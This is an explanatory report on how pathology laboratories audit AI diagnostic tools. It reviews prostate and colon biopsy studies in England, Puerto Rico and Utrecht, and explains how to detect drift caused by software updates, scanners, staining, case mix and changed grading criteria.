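After the investigation, the laboratory usually resets the chart to zero. Hubig and colleagues point out that this makes sense only if the laboratory has found and fixed the problem. If it isn't sure it has, it can restart the chart partway up, so that a second signal comes sooner if the discordances continue.

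## What comparisons in working laboratories have found

A laboratory planning an audit needs to estimate how many disagreements it will find, how many will matter and how long they will take to settle. Little evidence was available in 2021. According to Matzko and colleagues, NICE, which assesses treatments and devices for the English health service, reviewed Paige Prostate that year, rated the evidence as low to moderate and saw a need for studies in British patients.

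Articulate Pro, an English prostate study, ran for about two years from June 2022 at hospitals in Oxford, Coventry and Bristol, with 11 specialist pathologists. It comes close to a full audit because, for part of the study, the pathologists recorded a diagnosis before they saw the AI output, and the protocol set out in advance which disagreements they had to settle.

### How Articulate Pro worked

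Browning and colleagues introduced the AI in four phases.

| Phase | What the pathologist saw | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline | No AI output | 564 |
| 2. Pilot | AI output after recording a diagnosis | 59 |
| 3. Staged reads | AI output after recording a diagnosis | 386 |
| 4. Concurrent reads | AI output whenever they wanted it | 604 |

The pilot includes the 11 cases that the third hospital completed before it abandoned staged reading, so the results for staged reads come from two hospitals. The paper calls the hospitals A, B and C to keep them anonymous.

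In the staged phase, disagreements about whether the patient had cancer required adjudication, with ASAP counted as cancer. So did differences in the highest grade, except those between Grade Groups 4 and 5. The reporting pathologist could order immunohistochemistry or ask a colleague before signing the final report. Each hospital also convened a discrepancy board of a pathologist and either a urologist, an oncologist or both. The board compared the unaided diagnosis with the final report and judged whether the difference could have affected the patient's care.

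The rules required adjudication in 91 of 250 cases at hospital A (36.4%) and 51 of 136 at hospital B (37.5%). Pathologists chose to adjudicate another 16. After adjudication, 21 of the 386 reports changed (5.4%), 19 of them in grade. The boards decided that five of the changes (1.3% of all reports) might have affected the patient's care.

| Before the AI | Final report | What it meant for the patient |
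|---|---|---|
| Grade Group 3 | Grade Group 2 | Active surveillance became an option, but he had hormones and radiotherapy |
| Grade Group 2 | Grade Group 3 | Doctors didn't offer active surveillance, and he had surgery |
| Grade Group 3 | Grade Group 4 | Treatment became more likely than watchful waiting |
| Benign | Grade Group 1 | He went on to active surveillance |
| Benign | ASAP | Doctors would repeat the biopsy sooner if his blood test rose |

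Grading disagreements caused most of the mandatory adjudications. The pathologist and the AI gave the same Grade Group in 117 of 183 cancers at hospital A (kappa 0.51) and 50 of 98 at hospital B (kappa 0.38). Excluding 18 differences between Grade Groups 4 and 5, there were 96 grading disagreements, equal to about two-thirds of the mandatory adjudications. The two grades were more than one step apart in only 26 cancers. The pathologists also disagreed with one another, with a kappa of 0.63 in a grading exercise before the study.

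### How much of the change was due to the AI

The 5.4% combines the effects of the AI and a second look. In 158 cases the pathologist ordered a stain or asked a colleague, but the study had no comparison group in which pathologists did the same without AI. Specialists often differ over grades, so a second look at 158 randomly chosen biopsies would probably have changed some reports too.

The list of changed cases supports this. In two of them, the pathologist gave Grade Group 3, the AI gave Grade Group 4 and the final report gave Grade Group 2. The AI output led the pathologist to reopen the case, but the final grade was lower than the pathologist's original grade, not higher as the AI had suggested. In two others, the rules didn't require adjudication because the pathologist and the AI had agreed on the grade or differed only between 4 and 5. Hospital B also routinely has a second pathologist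 re-report every prostate biopsy, so it might have made some of its nine changes without AI.

The pathologists who gave second opinions knew their colleague's diagnosis and the AI's output. Browning and colleagues chose this because it matches normal practice, where a pathologist usually asks a colleague a specific question, such as whether a borderline tumour belongs in one grade or the next. About half the regraded cases ended with a grade that neither the colleague nor the AI had given, so these pathologists weren't simply choosing between the two. But a pathologist who deferred to a colleague would have left the report unchanged, and the case would not appear among those regraded. The original diagnosis stood in about 137 adjudicated cases, and nobody re-read those slides blind.

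The protocol also did not require anyone to re-read the 43 cases with a final diagnosis of benign and no AI flag. The AI's sensitivity in the staged phase (96.7% at hospital A and 96.4% at hospital B) therefore does not account for any cancer that both the pathologists and the AI missed.

One of the five important changes might have happened without the AI. The pathologist who had noticed the tiny focus was already considering a stain and might have ordered it anyway. In that case, the AI would have led to a change that could affect care for only four of the 386 patients.

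Experiments with the same software suggest a larger benefit. The review *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology* cites a study in which 18 pathologists read 610 biopsies. With AI, their sensitivity rose from 88.7% to 96.6%, so they missed about 70% fewer cancers. In the English hospitals, only two patients' diagnoses changed from benign to cancer or ASAP. The English pathologists were all specialists and could order stains and consult colleagues before committing to a diagnosis, so they had fewer errors for the AI to catch. Browning and colleagues suggest that general pathologists might gain more.

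Browning and colleagues disclose that Paige, the manufacturer, was the industrial partner in the application for public funding, and that one author worked for Paige and another had done so during the study. Both helped with the manuscript, and one also contributed to the study design. The lead investigator has no direct financial relationship with Paige and, according to the paper, the company took no part in the statistical analysis. That is a reasonable safeguard, but the choice of what to measure can favour a product as much as the analysis can.

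### Why the AI seemed more accurate in concurrent reads

The AI raised fewer false alarms once pathologists could see its output from the start. Its specificity, the share of benign cases in which it flagged nothing, increased.

| | Staged reads | Concurrent reads |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 23 of 39 (59%) | 60 of 67 (90%) |
| Hospital B | 20 of 26 (77%) | 28 of 34 (82%) |
| Hospital C | Not measured | 26 of 26 (100%) |

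Browning and colleagues think the small number of benign cases in the staged phase is the most likely explanation, and they describe the two phases' confidence intervals as fairly similar. Their account fits hospital B, but at hospital A the intervals don't overlap (42% to 74% in staged reads, 80% to 96% in concurrent reads), and a gap that wide would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

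Incorporation bias could account for part of it, because the study judged the AI against final reports that the AI had influenced. A pathologist inclined to call a doubtful focus benign might call it ASAP after seeing the AI's flag, and the study would then count a false alarm as a correct flag. If this happened in five of hospital A's concurrent cases, the AI's true specificity there was 83%, not 90%.

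The bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap. To bring the figure down to 59%, pathologists would have had to relabel about 35 benign cases, which would have sharply reduced the share of benign diagnoses. But that share was 20% in the concurrent phase, compared with 16% in the staged phase and 18% before the AI was introduced. Some of the gap may come from a different mix of biopsies. In the concurrent phase, pathologists did not record a diagnosis before seeing the AI output, so nobody can work out how often a flag changed a pathologist's mind.

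In a survey at the end of the study, the pathologists ranked reassurance about benign cases as the AI's most useful function. But of the 54 cases in the staged phase in which the AI flagged nothing, 11 ended with a diagnosis of cancer or ASAP. Most of these 11 were ASAP, and most men in the study had cancer, so even a good tool would leave some positive cases unflagged. Still, a pathologist who treated an unflagged biopsy as almost certainly benign would have been too confident.

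### Three years of second reads in Puerto Rico

From June 2020 to May 2023, CorePlus, an independent laboratory in Puerto Rico, used Galen Prostate, made by the Israeli company Ibex, as a second reader for every prostate biopsy. Santa-Rosario, Gustafson and colleagues (2024) describe this use, which covered 9,267 cases and 122,441 slides, in *Validation and three years of clinical experience*.

In 2020, Liron Pantanowitz and colleagues described the algorithm that Galen Prostate is based on. They had already used it as a second reader on more than 11,000 slides in routine practice.

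CorePlus first validated the software on 1,279 slides from 101 past cases. The software detected cancer on individual slides with a sensitivity of 96.6% and a specificity of 96.7%. It missed nine cancerous slides, but in each case it flagged another slide from the same patient. It was less accurate at separating Grade Group 1 from higher grades, with a sensitivity of 81.1% and a specificity of 82.1%.

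In routine use, the software raised an alert if it gave a high cancer score to a case the pathologist had called benign, or a higher grade to one the pathologist had called Grade Group 1 or ASAP. The pathologist responsible for the case reviewed the alert, occasionally with a colleague, before signing the report. The yearly figures are the closest these studies come to a repeated audit.

| | 2020–21 | 2021–22 | 2022–23 |
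|---|---|---|---|
| Cases the pathologist called benign | 1,558 | 1,428 | 1,399 |
| Cancer alerts | 656 (42%) | 528 (37%) | 549 (39%) |
| Diagnoses changed | 56 (3.6%) | 47 (3.3%) | 33 (2.4%) |
| Cases called Grade Group 1 or ASAP | 623 | 670 | 691 |
| Grade alerts | 107 (17%) | 111 (17%) | 162 (23%) |
| Grades changed | 9 | 7 | 8 |

The yearly counts add up to 136 changed benign diagnoses, though the text of the paper gives 128.

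Only 5.7% of the slides from benign cases triggered a cancer alert, but with about 13 slides per case, nearly 40% of the benign cases had at least one. If the alerts had been spread randomly across slides, about 53% of the benign cases would have had one, so the alerts did cluster within patients, but not enough to save the pathologists much work. In the validation, the usual causes were shrunken glands, inflammation and stray tissue from the seminal vesicles, all of which can look like cancer.

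A laboratory that saw these figures in its own audit would need to find out why the share of benign diagnoses that changed fell from 3.6% to 2.4%. A trend that steep would appear by chance about once in 20 times, so the fall may not be real. If it is real, pathologists may have learned from earlier alerts and overlooked fewer cancers, or they may have grown tired of alerts that were wrong more than 90% of the time and begun to dismiss some that were right. An independent reviewer would have to re-examine a sample of the dismissed alerts to tell which.

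Santa-Rosario and colleagues don't discuss why grade alerts jumped in the third year, by far more than chance would explain, while the number of changed grades stayed flat. New software, a different stain, a new scanner or more lenient grading by pathologists could have caused the jump. The paper's tables don't show which software version was running.

The paper measures the benefit with a trademarked metric called AI Impact, the number of reports changed after an alert divided by the total number of cases. It was 1.5% for cancer alerts and 0.26% for grade alerts, or about 1.8% in total. Santa-Rosario and colleagues treat every change as an error avoided, but no independent reviewer confirmed the new diagnoses. The system also raised no alert when a pathologist diagnosed cancer and the AI found none, so it could catch missed cancers but not false diagnoses of cancer.

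An individual pathologist's AI Impact is also hard to interpret. It ranged from about 0.75% to 3.5%, which the paper attributes to differences in the pathologists' performance. A low figure could mean that a pathologist misses little or that they dismiss every alert. Santa-Rosario and one other author hold shares in Ibex.

CorePlus has since begun using the same software for first reads, so pathologists have its help with grading and measuring from the start. This may save them time, but AI Impact depends on a diagnosis made before the alert, and a first read with the software doesn't include one.

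### Alternating fortnights in Utrecht

The Utrecht group that tested AI on lymph nodes ran a parallel trial on prostate biopsies. Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, allocated 82 patients to an AI group or a control group in alternating fortnights. In the control group, pathologists had H&E slides and immunohistochemistry for every biopsy. In the AI group, they had H&E slides and the AI output, and ordered immunohistochemistry only when they needed it. According to the trial's entry in the ISRCTN registry of clinical studies, pathologists saw the AI output during their first assessment, so these were concurrent reads.

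The AI group used 45% less immunohistochemistry per patient found to have cancer, which saved €1,700, or 34 stains at €50 each. Pathologists felt confident in 80% of their diagnoses with AI and 56% without it. They took a median of 139 seconds per slide with AI and 112 seconds without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

However, pathologists in the AI group both gained the software and stopped staining every biopsy, and no group made only the second change. At the English hospitals, pathologists without AI had stained between 26% and 40% of cases. A laboratory that stains every biopsy could therefore probably save a good deal of money by staining only the doubtful ones, with or without AI.

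Articulate Pro is better evidence on this point, because its pathologists ordered stains as needed both before and after the hospitals introduced the AI. The share of cases with immunohistochemistry fell from 39% to 24% at hospital A, from 26% to 14% at hospital B and from 40% to 21% at hospital C. A weakness is that the study compares an earlier period with a later one, and half the pathologists at hospital C were new in the later period, but the fall was large at all three hospitals.

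Using fewer stains saves money but leaves an auditor with fewer cases that have a firm answer. The Utrecht trial required immunohistochemistry for every slide on which the AI-assisted pathologist saw no cancer, which provided an independent check on the cases that a review of disagreements would skip. Slides that pathologists called cancer without a stain didn't get this check. With only 64 cancer patients across the two groups, the trial was also too small to compare how many cancers each group missed. The disclosures for ASCO's *The CONFIDENT-P trial*, a conference abstract about the study, list research funding from Paige to Flach's institution.

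### What the misses would have done to patients

None of the prostate studies followed patients for long enough to see how the errors affected them. In *Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors*, Evans, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) used medical records to try to estimate the effects of errors made by IGUANA, software that sorts colon biopsies into normal and abnormal. Its developers want it to report the normal ones without a pathologist. The study used past cases, so no patient was at risk.

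IGUANA misclassified 220 of 5,054 slides as normal, affecting 164 of 2,080 patients (7.9%). A specialist pathologist and a trainee re-read the missed slides. A clinical team reviewed the patients' records and scored the harm each miss would have caused, on a scale the Royal College of Pathologists uses after pathologists' errors. The team could fully score 129 patients.

| Harm if nobody had caught the miss | Patients |
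|---|---|
| None | 114 |
| Minimal | 10 |
| Minor | 3 |
| Moderate | 1 |
| Major | 1 |

Most misses would have been harmless because another biopsy from the same patient showed the problem, or because the missed growth was a low-risk polyp that the doctor had already removed. The worst miss was an unusual type of cancer made up mostly of signet ring cells, in which a bubble of mucus pushes the nucleus to one side. If the 129 patients are typical of the 164, about 19 of the 2,080 patients, or just under 1%, would have come to some harm.

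Whether a laboratory compares slides or whole cases affects its estimate of harm as much as its count of false alarms. When the team assumed that each missed slide was the patient's only biopsy, 57% of the misses would have caused some harm. Scoring harm by slide will therefore make the software look more dangerous than it is, but scoring by case relies on the AI catching the disease on another slide from the same case.

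Evans and colleagues conclude that the tool may be more suitable for use than its error rate suggests. That seems fair if a pathologist checks its output. One major harm among 2,080 patients is harder to accept if the tool issues reports alone, and the count leaves out any disease that the original pathologist also missed. David Snead, one of the authors, is a director of Histofy, a company that sells pathology algorithms.

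Some of the original diagnoses were also wrong. On re-reading, ten of the 218 missed slides that the pathologists could retrieve were normal or had only trivial changes. Evans and Snead (2024), in *Understanding the errors made by artificial intelligence algorithms in histopathology*, report that in IGUANA's first study, several of the false alarms in which the software was most confident were abnormal slides wrongly labelled normal.

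### How much work each change takes

The table scales the English and Puerto Rican figures to a hospital with 1,000 prostate biopsies a year. Its last row assumes each second look takes ten minutes, which is probably too long for a pathologist checking an alert on their own case and too short for a formal second opinion.

| Per 1,000 biopsies | English hospitals | Puerto Rican laboratory |
|---|---|---|
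| Cases needing a second look | 409 | 228 |
| Reports changed | 54 | 17 |
| Second looks per changed report | 7.5 | 13 |
| Hours of second looks | 68 | 38 |

The English hospitals changed three times as many reports, mainly because they investigated nearly every difference in grade, whether the AI's grade was higher or lower. The rates of missed cancers were similar. The English pathologists changed two of the 67 diagnoses they had first recorded as benign (3.0%), and the Puerto Rican pathologists changed 3.1%. The English figure comes from only two patients, so the match may be chance, but the two rates give a laboratory a rough idea of what to expect.

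The work per change is greater if only changes that might affect care are counted. The English pathologists looked again 32 times for each one, which would take more than five hours at ten minutes a look. This estimate is uncertain because it is based on five such changes in 386 cases, and the true rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 3%.

Ignoring small differences in grade would save time but miss most of the useful changes. If the English rules had covered only differences of two or more Grade Groups, the number of grading adjudications would have dropped from about 96 to 26. The remaining adjudications would have led to only four of the 19 grade changes, and to one of the three that might have affected treatment.

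A coarser comparison takes much less work. Ko and colleagues used their AI only to sort stomach and bowel biopsies into malignant, precancerous or neither, and pathologists had to review about 3% of the slides. With such broad categories, the system can't detect errors in grading. Because it runs after the report, it can use scans at 20× magnification, which need less storage than the 40× scans they consider necessary for diagnosing on screen.

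Sampling saves the most time but misses the most errors. If the 1,000-biopsy hospital did a staged read on one case in ten, it could expect about 41 second looks and five changed reports a year. Based on the English figures, there is a 27% chance that none of the 100 sampled patients would have a change that mattered to their care. A sample that size can help track how often pathologists and the AI disagree, but most of the patients with an important error would be among the 900 whose cases nobody checked.

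## How the AI's performance changes and how an audit detects it

An unexplained jump in alerts, such as the one in the Puerto Rican laboratory's third year, could come from the software, the stain, the scanner or the pathologists. An audit that records the right data can usually narrow down the cause, because each one affects different measurements first.

A fixed version of the software should give the same output every time it analyses the same image. Janowczyk, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) describe in *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* how Geneva University Hospitals builds and monitors its own AI tools. They argue that such a tool shouldn't drift on its own, so if its results shift, the laboratory should first check staining, scanning or data handling. A laboratory whose AI runs in a vendor's cloud also has to check whether the vendor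 has updated it.

| What changed | What moves first in the audit data | What holds steady |
|---|---|---|
| Software or alert threshold | The share of cases flagged, overnight | Image colour and sharpness |
| Scanner | Image colour and sharpness, on that scanner only | AI outputs on stored scans |
| Staining or tissue preparation | Image colour or texture, on every scanner | AI outputs on stored scans |
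| Patients | AI flags and pathologists' cancer diagnoses, together | AI outputs on stored scans and rescanned slides |
| Diagnostic criteria | Pathologists' diagnoses, without the AI's | Image colour and AI outputs |

### Software updates and thresholds

One of Geneva's tools detects *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium, on slides with a brown antibody stain. While still testing the tool, the team retrained it on patches of tissue that pathologists had flagged. Specificity on individual patches rose from 88% to 94%, roughly halving the rate of false alarms, and sensitivity stayed at 93%. The two specificity figures may not be exactly comparable because the team had also added 630 patches to the test.

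An update like this would show up in an audit as a sudden fall in the number of cases that only the AI flagged. This is an improvement, but it makes the old baseline too high. A laboratory that kept using that baseline would be slow to notice if false alarms rose again.

A new threshold can have the same abrupt effect without any change in the AI's scores. On the lymph-node slides in Utrecht, for example, lowering the alert level from red outlines to orange would have doubled the number of flags. The auditor can tell a threshold change from a model change by rerunning stored scans, because the raw scores will differ from the originals only if the model changed.

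### A new scanner

Pathologists may not notice a scanner change that matters to the AI. *Automatic grading of HER2 immunohistochemical whole-slide images* compares images from three scanners of HER2, a protein that helps to determine breast cancer treatment. One scanner produced such dense brown that strongly stained areas could lose detail, another muted the brown, and the third had more background noise. These differences generally didn't trouble pathologists. (Each scanner was at a different hospital, so local staining may explain some of them.)

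The cleanest way to measure the effect of changing scanners is to scan the same slides on both machines. *Validation of MSIntuit as an AI-based pre-screening tool for MSI detection* did this for MSIntuit, software that predicts microsatellite instability (MSI), a genetic feature of some bowel cancers that affects treatment. The study measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen slide with the feature scores higher than one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. MSIntuit had an AUC of 0.88 on both scanners, and its scores on the two had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.82 and 0.70 for two other methods.

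Other tools have also performed consistently across scanners. *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images* tested tumour-outlining software on one set of cases scanned with five scanners, and its average overlap with the correct outline ranged only from 82.9% to 84.6%. *Association of artificial intelligence-powered and manual quantification of programmed death-ligand 1 (PD-L1)* found no significant difference between two scanners in an AI's scores for a stain used to choose cancer drugs, though it tested only six slides, each scanned ten times per machine.

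A laboratory can't assume that its own product is as robust. Developers build specialised tools on large general-purpose models called foundation models, and *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) reports that the outputs of these models change with the scanner. The outputs of the weaker methods in the MSIntuit comparison also changed with the scanner.

A scanner change can be unsafe even if the AUC stays the same. Suppose a new scanner lowers every score by 0.1. The slides stay in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change, but cancers that used to score just above the alert threshold now fall below it. The laboratory should therefore compare each slide's flag and raw score from the old scanner with those from the new one.

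How much testing a new scanner needs is a matter of judgement. In *Is Your Pathology AI Really Ready?*, Allerton (2026) discusses the Digital Pathology Association's 2026 recommendations with their lead author. Under these recommendations, laboratories can replace full revalidation with a study showing that the AI performs consistently on the old and new scanners. The recommendations also advise validating the scanner and the AI separately to tell which is at fault. Geneva is stricter about a new scanner model, treating it as a major change that requires comprehensive revalidation. For a replacement of the same model, it may do no more than compare the colours of a reference slide and check that the AI's outputs stay within set limits.

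### Staining and tissue preparation

Stain changes are harder to isolate because a laboratory can't easily restain the same slice of tissue. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) simulated them in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology*. They mathematically separated each image into its purple and pink stains, then recombined these with different strengths or shades, using measurements from real slides. They tested 306 models that predict MSI on images from 738 patients with bowel cancer.

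The gap between each model's highest and lowest AUC across the original images and four simulated stains ranged from 0.007 for the most robust model to 0.079 for the least. A gap of 0.079 could mean a fall from 0.90 to about 0.82, which would be a serious loss. Models with a higher AUC tended to be slightly more robust, but the relationship was weak, so a laboratory can't choose a stain-resistant product by AUC alone.

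The simulated extremes came from different staining recipes, so gradual drift within one laboratory would normally be smaller. But recolouring an image leaves the tissue's structure intact, so the experiment can't show the effect of thicker slices, folds or poor fixation.

*Algorithm-assisted diagnosis of Hirschsprung's disease* gives some evidence on differences between hospitals. Its software looks for nerve cells that are missing from part of the bowel in this disease. On slides from four hospitals, all scanned on the same scanner model, it found 100% of the cases with nerve cells at three hospitals and 97.5% at the fourth. The scanner model cannot explain the lower figure, which might reflect tissue preparation, staining, the patients or chance, since a single miss in 40 cases would give 97.5%. The software also found 100% on two other makes of scanner.

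### Different patients and new criteria

If the hospital sees fewer patients with cancer, the AI will flag fewer cases even if its accuracy is unchanged. In the Utrecht lymph-node trial, a perfect AI would have flagged 25% of specimens in one set of fortnights and 38% in the other because the case mix differed.

The share of flags that are right also depends on how common cancer is. Suppose the AI flags 95% of cancers and 6.7% of benign biopsies. If 40% of patients have cancer, about 90% of its flags are right. If only 20% have cancer, this drops to about 78%. Pathologists would find the AI less trustworthy, although its error rates for cancers and for benign biopsies are unchanged.

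A change in diagnostic criteria can change the correct answer while the software stays the same. Nash and colleagues list this among the causes of drift in radiology, and it happens in pathology too. In 2014, specialists from the International Society of Urological Pathology agreed that all cribriform (sieve-like) prostate glands should count as Gleason pattern 4. Some had previously counted as the less aggressive pattern 3. An AI trained on the older grades would keep using them. If this affected 20 of a hospital's 400 cancers, the audit would find up to 20 more discordances, all with the pathologist's grade higher than the AI's.

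A reference set won't reveal that the AI's grades are outdated unless someone updates the set's diagnoses. Until then, the audit will count the AI's answers as correct when they match grades that pathologists no longer use.

### Building a baseline and rerunning it

The University of Texas Medical Branch in Galveston validated Ibex's prostate software on slides that could serve as a reference set. Albert (2025) reports in the magazine *CAP TODAY* that the department chose 318 slides from its archive, 104 with cancer and 214 without. The slides included high- and low-grade cancers, tiny cancers, unusual variants and benign tissue that resembles cancer. A senior pathologist reviewed every slide to confirm the original diagnosis and, for cancers, the Gleason score.

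The AI rated 91% of the cancers as high probability and the rest as medium, so its sensitivity was 100% if medium counts as detection. It also rated two benign slides as high, which gives a specificity of 99% for a high rating.

If the department reran these slides after an update, it could detect a decline in the AI's performance before it missed a cancer. About nine of the cancers were originally rated medium. If the updated AI rated 20 of them medium, sensitivity would still be 100%, but the scores would be closer to the level at which the AI misses cancers. The laboratory should therefore keep each slide's rating, and preferably its raw score, along with the overall result.

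An AI that detects all 104 cancers could still miss up to about 3% of cancers in general. The department selected the slides, and a third of them are cancers, so the share that the AI flags shouldn't be used as the expected rate for everyday work.

Rerunning a reference set is an efficient way to detect a software change because the slides are identical each time. If an update changed the result on 1% of similar slides, a rerun of all 318 would have a 96% chance of including at least one affected slide, compared with 4% for a set of four. Geneva checks four slides per scanner model every quarter, and again after events such as a scanner software update. That should catch a badly malfunctioning scanner, but it can easily miss a problem that affects one slide in 20.

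The laboratory also has to decide whether to store scans, glass slides or both. Rerunning saved scans tests only the software, because the scans don't reflect later changes in the scanner. If the laboratory rescans the glass slides, it tests the scanner as well. Slides can fade over the years, though, which may also change the AI's scores. When a new scanner arrives, the laboratory can avoid this problem by scanning the slides on the old and new machines in the same week. Between scanner changes, it can rerun the saved scans as well as rescan the slides. If the saved scans' scores are unchanged but the rescanned slides score lower, the cause is the scanner or fading.

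Neither version tests today's staining. To test it, the laboratory can cut and stain new slices from stored tissue blocks, although a tiny cancer may be missing from the next slice. With antibody stains, it is easier to run the AI on control tissue, which would test the stain, the scanner and the software together. For HER2, laboratories usually put control tumours with a known HER2 status on the same slide as the patient's sample (Calderaro, Morement and colleagues, 2025, *The case for homebrew AI in diagnostic pathology*).

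| Test | Software | Scanner | Staining | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun stored scans | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rescan the same glass slides | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Stain new slices from stored blocks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Track live images and AI outputs | If outputs shift | Usually | Usually | Usually |
| Compare live outputs with adjudicated diagnoses | If accuracy changes | If accuracy changes | If accuracy changes | If accuracy changes |

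The laboratory should keep the reference slides out of any material it sends back for retraining. Otherwise the next version may do well on them because it has trained on them.

### Test cases from outside

Test cases from an outside organisation would save a laboratory from building its own set, but they share the weakness that the College of American Pathologists sees in proficiency testing, and can miss local drift. If a laboratory's purple stain has been getting weaker for six months but the outside organisation sends well-stained slides, the AI may make no errors on them while its accuracy on the laboratory's own patients' slides falls.

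How much an outside test misses depends on what the laboratory is sent. Ready-made scans test only the software, glass slides also test the scanner, and unstained slices test the laboratory's staining too. None of them tests how local staff fix the tissue or whether the patients have changed. The College therefore recommends that each laboratory use standard methods to monitor the AI's performance on its own work and the stability of the images the AI receives.

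Outside cases are still useful because they can reveal a mistake in the laboratory's own reference diagnoses. Geneva takes part in an external scheme that assesses slide cutting, staining and scanning. But the scheme's digital module covers only H&E slides, so it excludes slides for the *Helicobacter* tool, which uses a different stain.

### Tracking images and output rates

Live tracking covers the patients and slides that a fixed set leaves out. In Geneva, a program called HistoQC measures the quality of incoming slides, which can reveal scanning artefacts or unusual staining. The hospital also tracks the share of slides that the *Helicobacter* tool calls positive, and the spread of scores within the positive and negative groups. If the positive scores start falling towards the threshold, the laboratory may notice the problem before the number of positives drops.

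Tracking the share of cases the AI flags needs no extra work from pathologists, but the share is a crude measure. If the AI normally flags 42% of prostate biopsies and the hospital has 250 in a quarter, chance alone will usually put the figure between 36% and 48%. The share can also stay the same while accuracy falls, for example if the AI misses 20 more cancers and raises 20 more false alarms.

The laboratory should also keep the tracking data long enough to investigate. In their radiology project, Luis and colleagues couldn't reanalyse one site's data because the system had deleted it after 30 days.

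### Do changed images mean lost accuracy?

In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) tested a model that sorts small patches of tissue into tumour and normal. For the baseline, they used patches from three hospitals with the same scanner. They then ran the unchanged model on patches from two other hospitals, each with a different scanner.

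| | Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Image difference (Mahalanobis distance) | About 130 times normal variation | About 270 times normal variation |
| Change in AUC | Down by about 0.25 | Up by 0.03 to 0.06 |
| Change in the model's confidence | Down by 0.05 to 0.06 | Up by 0.09 to 0.12 |

By this measure, hospital 5's images were twice as far from the baseline as hospital 4's, yet the model did slightly better on them. On two other measures, both hospitals were at about 25 times normal variation. An alarm based on any of these measures would have gone off at both hospitals, although the model had lost accuracy at only one.

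The model's confidence was a better guide. Guan and Zhou calculated it from p, the probability of tumour that the model gave each patch:

confidence = average of 2 × |p − 0.5|

A patch with a probability of 0.95 scores 0.90, and one with 0.53 scores 0.06. At hospital 4, more probabilities were close to 0.5, and the model confused more tumour with normal tissue.

The confidence measure is useful because it needs no confirmed diagnoses, but the evidence for it comes from only two hospitals. Guan and Zhou drew 20 batches of 5,000 patches from each hospital, and all 20 from each showed the same pattern. But hospital 4 had only 34,904 patches, so its batches overlapped heavily and were not 20 independent tests. A model can also be confidently wrong, and a run of difficult cases would lower its confidence even if nothing had gone wrong.

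Radiology studies have also had mixed results. In *CheXstray*, Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022) simulated changes in a stream of chest X-rays and found that their measure of change tracked the AI's accuracy well. Merkow and colleagues had less success with real X-rays from the COVID-19 pandemic. From May 2020, for instance, the AI became better at detecting lung opacity (hazy areas on the X-ray), although the data had changed substantially.

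A laboratory therefore shouldn't switch off its AI only because the images have changed. It also shouldn't assume the AI is still accurate just because the images look stable, since a software update can reduce accuracy without changing the images.

### Comparing live outputs with adjudicated diagnoses

The direct way to measure accuracy is to compare the AI's outputs with adjudicated diagnoses for recent patients, including a random sample of cases where the pathologist and the AI agreed. For routine monitoring, Janowczyk and colleagues suggest that a qualified person re-read cases without the AI at set intervals, using a selection that covers the range the laboratory expects. Calderaro and colleagues expect automated systems to do much of the monitoring in future, but still consider periodic review by an expert pathologist essential.

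The main weakness of these audits is that they detect changes slowly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 95% to 90%, the laboratory needs about 430 confirmed cancers from before the change and another 430 from after it. A hospital that diagnoses 400 prostate cancers a year would need more than a year to collect each set. If a software fault caused the fall, rerunning the AI on stored scans might detect it in an afternoon.

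This comparison also can't identify the cause of a decline by itself. If sensitivity has fallen, the laboratory still needs the reference set and the image measurements to tell a bad update from a weak stain.

### The routine in Pittsburgh

The University of Pittsburgh's Computational Pathology and AI Center of Excellence had no formal guidelines to follow, so it wrote its own monitoring procedures. Albert described them in December 2025.

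| How often | Which tools | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | Antibody-stain scoring | Control |
| Monthly | Stain scoring and others, including prostate cancer and acid-fast bacteria (such as those that cause tuberculosis) | Comparison with the tool's original standard output |
| At least every six months (the goal) | Prostate cancer and acid-fast bacteria | Standard data set with known answers |

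It makes sense to check the stain-scoring tool most often, because its result depends directly on how dark the stain is, which can vary between batches. Rerunning stored scans every day through a fixed version of the prostate tool would nearly always give the same answer, so it would be more useful to rerun them after every update.

Matthew Hanna, a pathologist at the center who also chairs the College of American Pathologists' AI committee, distinguishes sudden failures from gradual ones. If a hospital switches to a laboratory information system that uses a different data format, the AI may go wrong in almost every case, and someone will notice within hours. Small changes in reagents or patients are harder to detect because their effects can build up slowly.

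If accuracy is checked every six months, a gradual failure could go unnoticed for months. At a hospital with 1,000 prostate biopsies a year, a fault that began just after one check could affect almost 500 cases before the next, unless the monthly comparison caught it. Hanna acknowledges that the right interval is unsettled. Albert's article doesn't report whether the checks have found any problems, and there is little experience elsewhere to compare them with. AI is much more common in radiology, but even there Cook, Klug and colleagues, who work on monitoring 17 algorithms at the Mayo Clinic, found few reports of practical experience (*State of the AI*, 2026).

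### When a stable average hides a decline

An AI can get much worse for a small group of patients with little effect on its overall accuracy. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 400 cancers a year, 20 of them a rare type, and the AI initially flags 95% of both rare and common cancers. After an update, it flags only 11 of the 20 rare cancers, down from 19. Its overall sensitivity falls from 95% to 93%, which could easily be chance. Among the rare cancers alone, however, a fall from 19 to 11 would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

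Separate figures won't reveal every decline. If the AI had still flagged 16 of the 20, the laboratory couldn't have told a decline from bad luck, so it should also review each rare cancer the AI misses.

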